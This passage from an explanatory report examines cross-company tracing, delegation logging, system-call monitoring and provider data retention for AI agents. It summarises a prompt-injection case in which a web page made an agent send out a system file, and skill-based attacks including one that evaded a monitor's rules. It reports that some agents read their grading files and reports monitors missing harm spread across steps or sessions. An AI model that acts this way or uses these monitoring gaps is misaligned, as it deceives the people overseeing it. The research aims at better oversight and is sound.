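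The trade site Business Tech Navigator reported that the project had released a stable specification from that repository. Wang's later, more specific account contradicts this, and the report was premature at best.

Companies have kept adopting the conventions anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began exporting traces that follow them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the instrumentation for new frameworks, a checking tool tests the telemetry, and engineers review the result. The project is trying this because instrumenting each framework by hand takes substantial engineering time. Neither announcement is a stable release of the conventions.

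This status affects anyone joining two companies' spans. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, existing instrumentation on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names until the user opts in to the latest experimental version. For example, the attribute `gen_ai.provider.name` used to be `gen_ai.system`. The manufacturer and the layout company could both follow the plan and still use different names, so their spans would need translating before a single search could cover them.

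### Where the tree breaks between companies

The complete tree depends on every company doing several optional things, and there are four common ways for it to fail.

If the customer-records vendor has no tracing, its two lines disappear from the tree, but the manufacturer still has its own span for the lookup. The tree can be misleading if that vendor also calls a subcontractor. W3C allows a service that collects no traces to forward `traceparent` unchanged. If the vendor does this, the subcontractor's span will have the manufacturer's span as its parent, and the tree will look as if the manufacturer had called the subcontractor directly.

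A vendor may also restart the trace by replacing the incoming trace-id with a new one. Under the W3C standard, vendors should restart the trace when their software can't parse the header and may do so for privacy, but they should keep restarts rare. After a restart, the layout company's work forms a separate tree that shares no identifier with the manufacturer's. The layout company could still record the connection, because an OpenTelemetry span can hold a link to a span in another trace, but an investigator would need the layout company's spans to find it.

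Sampling leaves gaps in the record even when every company takes part. Recording everything is expensive, so tracing products keep only some traces, and there is no agreed method for choosing them. Suppose the manufacturer keeps every trace, while the file server, the customer-records vendor, the layout company and the distributor each keep one in ten, chosen independently. All four would keep their part of the trace for only one sales report in 10,000, on average.

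The sampled flag is meant to prevent this. If all four companies kept every trace the manufacturer had marked with a 1, the tree would be complete. But the W3C standard makes the flag only a recommendation, because the caller may be malicious or faulty, or the vendor may have far more traffic than the caller. The companies could instead all apply the same rule to the trace-id, which is preferably random, and so keep the same traces. Level 2 of the standard, a minor update W3C has been preparing, adds a flag for random trace-ids, which should make this method more dependable.

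Some products decide whether to keep a request's trace after the request finishes, based on its duration or outcome. A rule that kept only slow and failed requests would probably have discarded the sales report's trace, because every call succeeded and the document arrived.

The fourth break comes when the vendor records everything and exports it only to its own store. The identifiers are intact, but the manufacturer has to get the spans from the vendor before the vendor deletes them.

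The manufacturer can't easily tell these failures apart. If a lookup has no vendor span beneath it, the vendor may not trace, or it may have started a new trace, dropped this one or kept it private. The manufacturer's span records whether an answer came back, but not what the vendor did to produce it.

Two products from October 2026 close part of the gap. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announces a public beta in which customers can have agent turns, model calls and tool use sent to a monitoring tool of their choice. The operator then gets the model provider's spans as well as its own. The provider's spans fit into the operator's tree only if they carry the trace-id from the operator's software. A manufacturer that buys its model through another cloud also depends on what that cloud exports.

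The other product works at the network level. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, has put a tracing service into open beta. The service creates spans for steps such as security rules and routing, and it accepts and forwards `traceparent`. If the distributor's portal were behind Cloudflare, the distributor could have a span for the upload containing the manufacturer's trace-id, even if the portal's own software recorded no traces. But customers set their own sampling rules, and from December the price depends on how much data they send and keep, which gives them a reason to keep less.

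### Anyone can forward a trace identifier

A trace-id is unsigned, and any company that receives it can send it on. The layout company receives the manufacturer's trace-id in step 5. If the layout company's agent, or an intruder in its systems, then called the file server with that trace-id, the file server would log the call as part of the sales report. The log would record the trace-id accurately, but the trace-id would not show who sent the request.

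Mistakes can have the same effect. If the manufacturer's software failed to start a new trace for the colleague's pay review, both jobs would appear in one tree, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the pay table was opened for the sales report. An investigator can connect the account behind an access token to a task only if the token's record and the trace-id are in the same log entry.

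W3C treats forged trace-ids as a security risk. An attacker could send a public service many requests under one trace-id and make its monitoring data useless, or set the sampled flag on every request and run up the service's tracing bill. W3C suggests protections that include limiting recording and treating callers who have not logged in differently. These protections are sensible, but they give vendors good reason to ignore trace context from callers they don't know.

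### Privacy and trust boundaries

The standard forbids tracing vendors from putting personal or otherwise sensitive information in `traceparent` or `tracestate`. But companies that receive the same random number can still work out that they served the same task. The file server's operator and the customer-records vendor could compare logs, using the same match an investigator would rely on, and learn that the manufacturer had combined pay data with customer data.

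W3C calls the privacy concerns about `traceparent` "theoretical rather than practical". Doty, who reviewed the standard for a W3C privacy group, was less comfortable and wrote that it minimised some risks and left some remedies unspecified or discouraged. One discouraged remedy is restarting the trace, which removes the privacy risk completely but also cuts the trace tree at that point.

The conflict is sharper for *baggage*, a separate header for information that the application's developers choose. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) gives `userId=alice` as an example. A manufacturer could use baggage to send the purpose of a task with every call, such as `task=quarterly-report`, which would have given the file server a basis for flagging the request for the pay table. But W3C describes baggage as mainly for systems within one trust boundary. It advises application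 owners to keep confidential information out of baggage or to remove baggage from requests that cross such a boundary. A careful manufacturer would therefore strip it before calling another company.

The baggage specification does not define where a trust boundary lies. Appelquist (2021) raised this in a review of a draft that required systems to keep baggage within "defined trust boundaries". The reply in W3C's *Distributed Tracing WG* was that boundaries differ too much between applications for a specification to set them. The 2024 version, which is not a full W3C standard, replaces the draft's MUST with advice. This is reasonable for a technical format, since only the manufacturer knows which vendors it trusts with the purpose of a task. It also means that two companies can follow the specification and make opposite decisions about the same header.

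### Security logs

Security teams often use a different format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022. It gives common names to events such as logins, file access and calls to a service. A single OCSF event can describe the actor, the action and the resource, so it can be useful by itself, but a span is better at showing which operation caused another.

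In the sales case, an OCSF event from the file server could show that the manufacturer's account opened the pay table, which the default agent spans leave out. A company could put the trace-id in the OCSF field for an identifier that correlates events. But OCSF is only a format for records, so passing the trace-id to the next company would still require something like Trace Context.

### What companies have to agree between themselves

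With a shared format, the investigator does not have to translate six logs by hand. If the companies use the same version of the conventions, one search can find every tool call in a trace, and an engineer who has never seen the layout company's software can read its spans. Requests to vendors are also much easier to write, because the manufacturer can ask for all spans with a particular trace-id instead of describing an afternoon's activity and hoping the vendor finds the right entries.

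The vendor's duty to answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract. A useful contract would require the vendor to continue the incoming trace, or record a link when it restarts one, and to respect the sampled flag on requests from the manufacturer's account. It would also set how long the vendor keeps spans and how quickly it hands them over. The parties would have to decide whether to include prompts and tool arguments. The layout company would probably resist including them, for the same commercial reasons that led A2A's designers to let agents keep their workings private.

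An affected third party has no such contract. It might find a `traceparent` value in its web log, but that value is random by design and would not identify the agent's operator.

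## Proof and experiment: what can be reconstructed from separate logs

Even if the contracts work and every company in the sales case gives the investigator its complete logs and traces, the investigator still has to decide which of the agent's actions belonged to the sales report and which to the pay review it may have prepared the same afternoon. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Cisco's log-analysis company Splunk, proved in June 2026 that ordinary logs can lack the information needed to do this. They also tested the usual ways of guessing in simulations.

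### One set of logs, two possible histories

The investigator in the model has a set of events, such as file reads and messages, and the causal links between them, which come from traces. Each event has attributes such as its actor, action, resource and time. The investigator does not know which delegation each event ran under, here the sales report or the pay review, because ordinary logs have no field for it.

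Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with one agent that works on two delegations, d1 and d2, at overlapping times. It uses three office tools and leaves two traces, A and B. The first three columns of the table show what the logs contain, and the others show possible assignments.

| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by tool | Another assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
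| 2 | Read a channel in Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d1 |
| 3 | Read a file in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d2 |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d1 |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d2 |

The paper presents the assignments by trace and by tool as two incompatible histories. The printed example fails because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A, so both rules give the same result. The last column corrects the example with a different assignment, in which d1 reads a file and a channel and posts a message, while d2 reads a file and a page and writes a document. This could happen if the agent's software kept both traces open while it switched between jobs, and it would produce the same logs.

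The general proof covers any set of at least two events, with any causal links and attributes, and two delegations, d1 and d2. It uses two different groups of events, S and S′, neither of them empty or containing every event. In one history, the events in S ran under d1 and the rest under d2. In the other, S′ replaces S. The logs contain the events, links and attributes but nothing that depends on which delegation each event ran under, so both histories produce identical logs. Any method that works only from those logs must give the same answer for both histories, and that answer is wrong for at least one. Mishra and Sharad call this *non-identifiability*.

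### What follows from the proof

The proof is short because it assumes that no attribute reveals the delegation, and the conclusion that the attributes can't reveal it follows almost immediately. The result is still useful because it shows that a better analysis tool or a more skilled investigator wouldn't help in that case. *Global Coherence* (2026) states the general principle for teams of agents: if two different situations give every participant the same view, the participants can't tell the situations apart by reasoning, however much they do.

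But real logs often violate the assumption. If the manufacturer's software starts a new trace for every request, the trace identifier also identifies the task. An access token issued for one job would also identify the task behind the calls made with it. The text of the model calls would probably identify the task too, because it usually includes the employee's request in the prompt. The proof therefore applies most directly to logs that contain only metadata, which is what OpenTelemetry's default settings produce.

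The proof shows what a log must add to guarantee an answer. It does not show that reconstruction is impossible in practice, or establish how often a sensible guess would be wrong.

### Four requirements for a usable record

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a system whose delegations an investigator can reconstruct without matching events by time.

1. Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier, which stays the same from one run to the next.
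2. The record keeps authority separate from causation. One delegation may cover several traces, and one trace may contain work for several delegations.
3. When an agent passes authority on, the record links the new delegation to its parent. A search for the sales report would then also return what the layout agent did for it.
4. Different tools use a common vocabulary for actions and resources, so that one search for "share" finds a posted message as well as a new link to a file.

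By their assessment, ordinary audit logs meet none of the first three and only part of the fourth. OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation identifier, but it doesn't define what one means. A company that adds a field called `delegation_id` still has to decide who may issue identifiers and how a sub-agent's identifier relates to its parent's. It also needs a way to mark missing information, because an empty field could otherwise mean that nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to record it.

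Session and task identifiers are a simpler alternative, but they identify runs of software. A retry may open a new session, and a sub-agent on another system will have its own. Neither session is linked to the original grant of authority.

### A gateway that labels each call

To meet the requirements, Mishra and Sharad propose a common information model, which defines the fields of each record, and a gateway that fills them in. The gateway can be a separate program on the network path, a wrapper around the agent's tools or part of the tool service itself. It works in four steps:

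1. It intercepts the agent's call to a tool.
2. It issues or checks the delegation identifier and ties it to a user who has logged in. For a sub-agent, it also records the parent delegation.
3. It translates the tool's own name for the operation into a standard verb. The required verbs are read, write, share and invoke.
4. It sends the record to the company's log store.

The record of the agent opening the pay table might look like this:

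```
time                         2026-10-05T14:02:11Z
event_id                     e2
delegation_id                sales-report-Q3
principal.user_id            employee_417
agent.agent_id               OfficeAgent
tool.name                    file-store
action.semantic              read
resource.id                  staff-pay.xlsx      (optional)
resource.sensitivity_label   restricted          (optional)
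```

This would settle whether the agent opened the pay table for the sales report or for the pay review. But the two fields that identify the file and its sensitivity are optional in the minimal specification, so a company could fill in every required field and still have a record showing only that the agent read something in the file store. Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of recorded actions with enough detail to reconstruct. The gateway design is stronger on the first measure. It deliberately leaves out prompts and file contents, which protects privacy but means the record can't show how the figures got from the table into the report.

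The gateway treats anything the agent reports about itself as an unverified note. If the agent could choose its own delegation identifier, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's harmless task. The gateway prevents this by issuing the identifiers, as long as the gateway is secure.

An insider could also split a job into many small delegations so that none looks alarming. For example, ten might each read one sensitive document and an eleventh might share the results. All eleven would still name the same user, so an investigator could find them by searching for that user, and the burst of activity might attract attention. The search would miss any action that bypassed the gateway, because such actions leave no record.

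That last limit matters most when other companies are involved. The manufacturer's gateway can label the request to the layout agent, but the layout agent's own tool calls run on another company's systems. To include them, the layout company would have to accept the manufacturer's identifier as the parent, run a compatible gateway and share its records.

### How the usual guesses performed

Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives on simulated data with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations. To imitate uneven tracing, they gave trace identifiers to only 60% to 80% of events, depending on the tool.

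The experiment ran three workflows 3,000 times each. One read from several tools in parallel and combined the results, another used several agents that passed work to each other, and the third retried after failures. The experiment compared three ways of grouping events without a delegation identifier. *Trace only* uses trace identifiers and falls back on session or task identifiers where a trace is missing. *Time window* groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, whichever works best for the workflow. *Combined* merges groups using traces, sessions, times, users, agents and tools, which is roughly what security teams do now.

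*Ambiguity* in the results is the number of groupings that fit the logs, so 1 is best. *Recall* is the share of a delegation's events that the method put in the right group. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets to show how the method did on its hardest cases.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
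| Parallel reads | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Several agents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text contradicts the table, giving 10,856 for the trace-only method and 0.79 for the combined method.

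The trace-only method usually gave a single answer. For two of the workflows, that answer left out about 95% of the delegation's events, because a typical delegation was split into 35 or 55 causally separate pieces. Traces worked much better in the workflow with several agents, where each delegation formed one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad attribute this to how they set up the simulation.

Perfect recall alone doesn't show that the combined method groups events correctly. The paper doesn't report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there. A method that put the whole company's activity into one group would also have perfect recall. In the sales case, such a method would find every action for the report but mix in the pay review, and the investigator needs to separate the two.

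The gateway method scored 1 on both measures only because the experiment took its correct answers from the same gateway that writes the delegation identifier into each record. The scores also cover only calls that passed through the gateway. The simulation sent each call through it with a probability of 80%, so only about 1% of the smallest delegations, which had 20 events, would have a complete record. Even with a probability of 95%, about 36% would. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether a company can force all of its agents' traffic through the gateway.

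The overhead looks modest. In a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events from real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average event size from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at production scale. They also estimate that common investigative questions would take one to three searches instead of five to fourteen, but they counted the steps themselves and did not time any investigators.

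### Correct guesses that the evidence doesn't support

Companies will increasingly use language models to read logs, and a model may fill in a missing link without marking it as a guess. Yun, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), using 64 saved agent actions from a simulated bank. In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. The agent gave its source as `in-3`, and a separate table recorded that `in-3` meant the bill. The researchers could withhold that table.

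In 28 of the cases, nobody could establish the agent's stated source without the table, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of these cases and was right in 22, while GPT-5.6 Luna named one in 21 and was right in 12. With the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a supported answer in 24 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 21.

A test that only counted right answers would have rated many of these guesses as good forensic work. Asking a second model wouldn't reliably catch them, since both models made the same correct but unsupported guess in 11 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer every time, while each model got at least 12 of the 64 cases wrong even with the table. So an investigation should probably use ordinary software to check links between records and language models for work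 that needs interpretation.

The study covered only citations inside one agent's log, in a single simulated environment. It still supports Mishra and Sharad's main recommendation to record the link at the time, because a company can't add it to old logs by asking a model what probably happened.

### Watching the agent's machine

A gateway records the calls that pass through it, and the agent's own log records what the agent's software reports. Both may miss what happens after an agent runs a script. The log might contain only one command and a success message, even though the script opened dozens of files and contacted several servers.

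Some researchers therefore record *system calls*, the requests every program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Monitoring these calls doesn't require the agent's cooperation, and it also covers the programs the agent starts.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this approach. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. It copies messages between the agent and the language model while they are unencrypted in the machine's encryption library. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files they open and their network connections.

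AgentSight links a model's reply to later system activity by tracking which programs started which others, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and matching names or addresses in the reply with those in the system calls. A second language model then checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

Zheng and colleagues reported three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The other cases involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six agents that delayed each other by locking shared files. The cases show that the tool can work, but the paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, with only three runs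 of each task per condition.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more thorough test. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, records system calls and network traffic, and applies fixed rules instead of relying on another model's judgment. The security rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on an approved list.

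The security test used five kinds of attack hidden in *skills*, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a task. Each task was run five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no alarm in the 32 runs where no attack took place. All four misses involved the same attack, which added a hostile destination to a software project's settings but never sent anything there. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace, so it broke no rule.

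AgentSpy also revealed problems that ordinary tests miss. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers inspected the system-level reports for these 88 combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them. In six of those 16, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88, at least one run reached the right result without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task.

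The experiment showed no significant slowdown from monitoring, but it could have detected only a large one. It compared ten runs with monitoring and ten without for each of 12 tasks, and run times varied widely. In eight of the 12 tasks, the median run was faster with monitoring, which must be due to chance.

### Linking a command to its effects

The assignment problem also occurs on a smaller scale in machine records. If two agents on one computer start the same program within a second of each other, the system calls may not show which agent was responsible for which copy. AgentSight infers the match from timing, much as Mishra and Sharad's simulation does with time windows.

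Wong and Chen (2026) take a more cautious approach in *ExecWeave*, which keeps the agent's reports and the machine's records as separate evidence. An optional feature links a command to a running program only if exactly one program fits within a window of up to three seconds, and it marks the link as inferred. Wong and Chen argue that blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than admitting the answer is unknown.

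This caution can still fail because ExecWeave's portable monitor takes periodic snapshots and can miss a program that starts and finishes between two of them. If it misses the right program and only one similar program remains, the system links the command to that one instead. Wong and Chen confirmed in tests that the system made no link when it had several candidates and made a false one when the true candidate was missing.

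ExecWeave also had much higher overhead. The median increase in running time ranged from 62% to 409% across three workloads. These were mainly rapid file operations, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's reply would probably slow down less. Still, the figures suggest that the low overheads reported for AgentSight don't apply to every monitor and task.

Shared identifiers make these links more reliable when the software provides them. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its log entries include identifiers for the run and for each tool call, which an investigator can use to match the entries with other records on the machine. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the session transcript can suggest that someone edited the transcript. But depending on the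 settings, OpenClaw deletes its records of a sub-agent as soon as the sub-agent finishes or keeps them for a limited time, by default 60 minutes after creation.

### Where the machine's record ends

AgentSight and AgentSpy can't record what a remote server does, because the server's programs make their system calls to a different operating system. On the manufacturer's machine, either tool could record a connection to the customer-records vendor, but not the vendor's database query, any request the vendor sent to a subcontractor, or the layout agent's work in step 5. If the manufacturer's agent started a tool server on its own machine, either tool would normally record that server's activity.

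Installing the monitor in more places would help only where one company controls the machines. An operator that rents a fully hosted agent may not even control the machine its agent runs on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise limits the monitor to what the deployer controls and treats any other agent as a black box.

The output itself can sometimes contain evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that slightly changes each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text, even if the logs are gone. For the sales report, this might separate the passages written by the manufacturer's agent from those written by the layout agent. Both companies would have had to install the method beforehand and register their keys with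 the auditor. The result would show only which agent wrote a passage, not which file its figures came from or what else the agent did.

### How much a partial record costs

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to trace a failure when part of the record is missing. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and human experts identified the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. An AI agent then tried to identify both from the record. With the full record, which included each component's inputs and the system's configuration, it identified the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

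An output-only record resembles what the manufacturer gets from the layout company under A2A. In this experiment, losing the inputs and configuration hurt the ability to find the exact step much more than the ability to find the responsible component. That difference would matter to a company that already knows the layout agent made the mistake and wants to prevent the next one.

Even with the full record, the investigating agent identified the decisive step in fewer than a third of cases. Letting it rerun parts of the failed task raised this only to 33%. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The task is also hard for people, and the experts often disagreed about the decisive step before settling on a common answer.

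Misuse presents the same problem when a harmful task is divided among several models, because each provider sees only its own part, which can look harmless. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves and tests this limit for monitors that check one agent's step at a time.

A monitor that sees messages from every session can still miss attacks that span them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that received the incoming messages from every session in a single long log. Both detected roughly half as many attacks when the warning signs were visible only across sessions. The log fitted easily within the model's input limit, so lost text doesn't explain the result. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better than either. The test was small, with 54 scenarios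 in each of two sets and monitors built on one family of models, but it suggests that whoever holds the joined record will also need a good way to select from it.

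## Deployed systems: what providers, operators and platforms can see

The experiments with partial records used systems that the researchers fully controlled. In live use, each company sees mainly its own traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what that traffic looks like to a model provider. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' software calls its models, and on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

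Anthropic can follow a Claude Code job from start to finish because it wrote the software and knows which requests belong together. For API traffic, only the customer knows this. Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into one session of agent activity, so the researchers analysed each tool call in isolation.

Each call came with its conversation history, which the study used in its classifications. But the provider can't reliably connect that history to a sub-agent's separate conversation or to next quarter's run under the same delegation. If the manufacturer in the sales case had bought its model directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether a prompt about a pay review, sent an hour after the sales report, was part of the same task.

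Anthropic also could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. One of the groups of similar actions with the highest risk scores involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, but Anthropic believes many such apparent thefts were security tests. A provider deciding whether to suspend an account would face the same doubt.

### How much human oversight the study found

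Claude classified the tool calls because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. By its estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that would be about 8,000 calls in a sample of that size. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so posting the sales report to the distributor's portal would probably count too.

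The 73% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers' checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But a person may also review an agent's output after the model call, inside the customer's own systems, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many tool calls, so the percentages describe calls, not agents. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks, where it might matter more, with 67% of calls having some, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

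The Claude Code data are better for showing how people supervise an agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

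Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The interruptions fit that explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. The data can't show whether anyone was watching the turns that nobody interrupted.

Comparable studies also cover only one company's product. A later study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, all in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, examined usage data from the AI search company Perplexity and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated.

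### What agent developers disclose

People outside the model provider depend on what an agent's developer publishes or builds into the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. AI research tools suggested 95 candidates, and the researchers kept those that could pursue complex goals with little supervision, act through tools and handle varied tasks. Each agent also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming, and to have either wide public interest or a significant developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion.

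The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources and did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four gave substantive comments.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
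| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Stable identification that websites can check | 7 |
| Identification that imitates an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
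| No public information on testing by third parties | 23 |

A product may have features that its public documents don't mention. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. The manufacturer would probably buy this kind of product, and it might have to ask a sales engineer or read a contract to find out.

The figures on identification matter most to an affected third party, which sees only the agent's visits. Programs usually identify themselves to a website with a short text label. Six of the agents used labels like the Chrome browser's, along with home or local network addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A signature would let the distributor's portal confirm which product made an upload, but not which customer had set the task.

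A website can't log a visit as an agent's if the agent looks like any other customer, and developers and websites disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works like a human assistant, and so need not obey a site's instructions to automated crawlers. Cloudflare separately documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels to get around blocks.

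Almost all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the makers of those models and Chinese developers ran their own. HubSpot's business agents, for example, use only OpenAI models and select them automatically. HubSpot can't anticipate every customer's use, and customers can't inspect the model's behaviour. What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each receive depends on how the developer or operator bought the model, so supplying the models for most agents doesn't necessarily let them see most agents' work.

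### Buying a model directly or through a cloud

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) when a customer buys Claude directly or uses Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry or the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. On Amazon Bedrock and in the version that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor. A customer who uses Claude through AWS therefore gives Anthropic the prompts on Claude Platform but not on Bedrock.

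The table compares the main routes under the terms the companies published in 2026. It leaves out special contracts and any features that need storage to work.

| Route | Who handles prompts and answers | What it keeps for safety monitoring | Does the model's maker receive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; otherwise depends on the customer's settings | Yes |
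| Claude through Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | 30 days for Fable models | Yes |
| Claude through Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days for Fable models; nothing for Opus 4.8 | No |
| Claude through Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Up to 30 days for Fable models | Unclear |
| GPT, direct from OpenAI | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| GPT through Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft | Flagged content, for possible human review | No |
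| GPT through Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No |
| Most Gemini models through Google Cloud | Google | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Yes |

The records an OpenAI model leaves depend on whether the operator buys it from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure. If the operator buys directly, OpenAI can keep the prompts from an unflagged task for 30 days. If the operator buys the same model through Azure, Microsoft keeps no such log of unflagged traffic, and OpenAI receives nothing.

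The entry is "unclear" because Google's and Anthropic's documents seem to conflict. Google requires Claude Fable 5 customers to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data where Google stores it, and Google mentions automated investigation by model providers. Google may also have left an older rule on its page. The manufacturer's lawyers would need a written answer.

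In June 2026, AWS required customers of Fable 5 to let it share their data with the model's provider. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and outputs were to go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since replaced that arrangement with its own review. Anyone investigating an old incident would need the terms in force at the time, because the current page could point to the wrong company.

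A cloud invoice also may not show which companies can see a customer's data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers one option hosted on Azure and another hosted by Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that even with the Azure option, content flagged by automatic safeguards can leave Azure for Anthropic to review. The article also quotes an anonymous online commenter who said that a large Dutch bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits a conflict of interests between a bank's privacy officers, who may want as few companies as possible to hold the records, and an investigator who would later need them.

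### Why providers keep prompts, and when they don't

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform, because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and an espionage campaign can look harmless until someone compares many requests.

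The same arrangement divides the evidence between platforms. An attacker who used accounts on both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service would leave part of the pattern with AWS and part with Anthropic.

Customers with sensitive data can often obtain zero data retention. OpenAI grants this only on approval and makes the customer responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's policies, so the operator has to do more of the monitoring. On AWS, an administrator can prohibit retention throughout an organisation, but the Fable models are then unavailable unless AWS has approved an exception.

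Zero retention usually has exceptions. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI can, after written notice, withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

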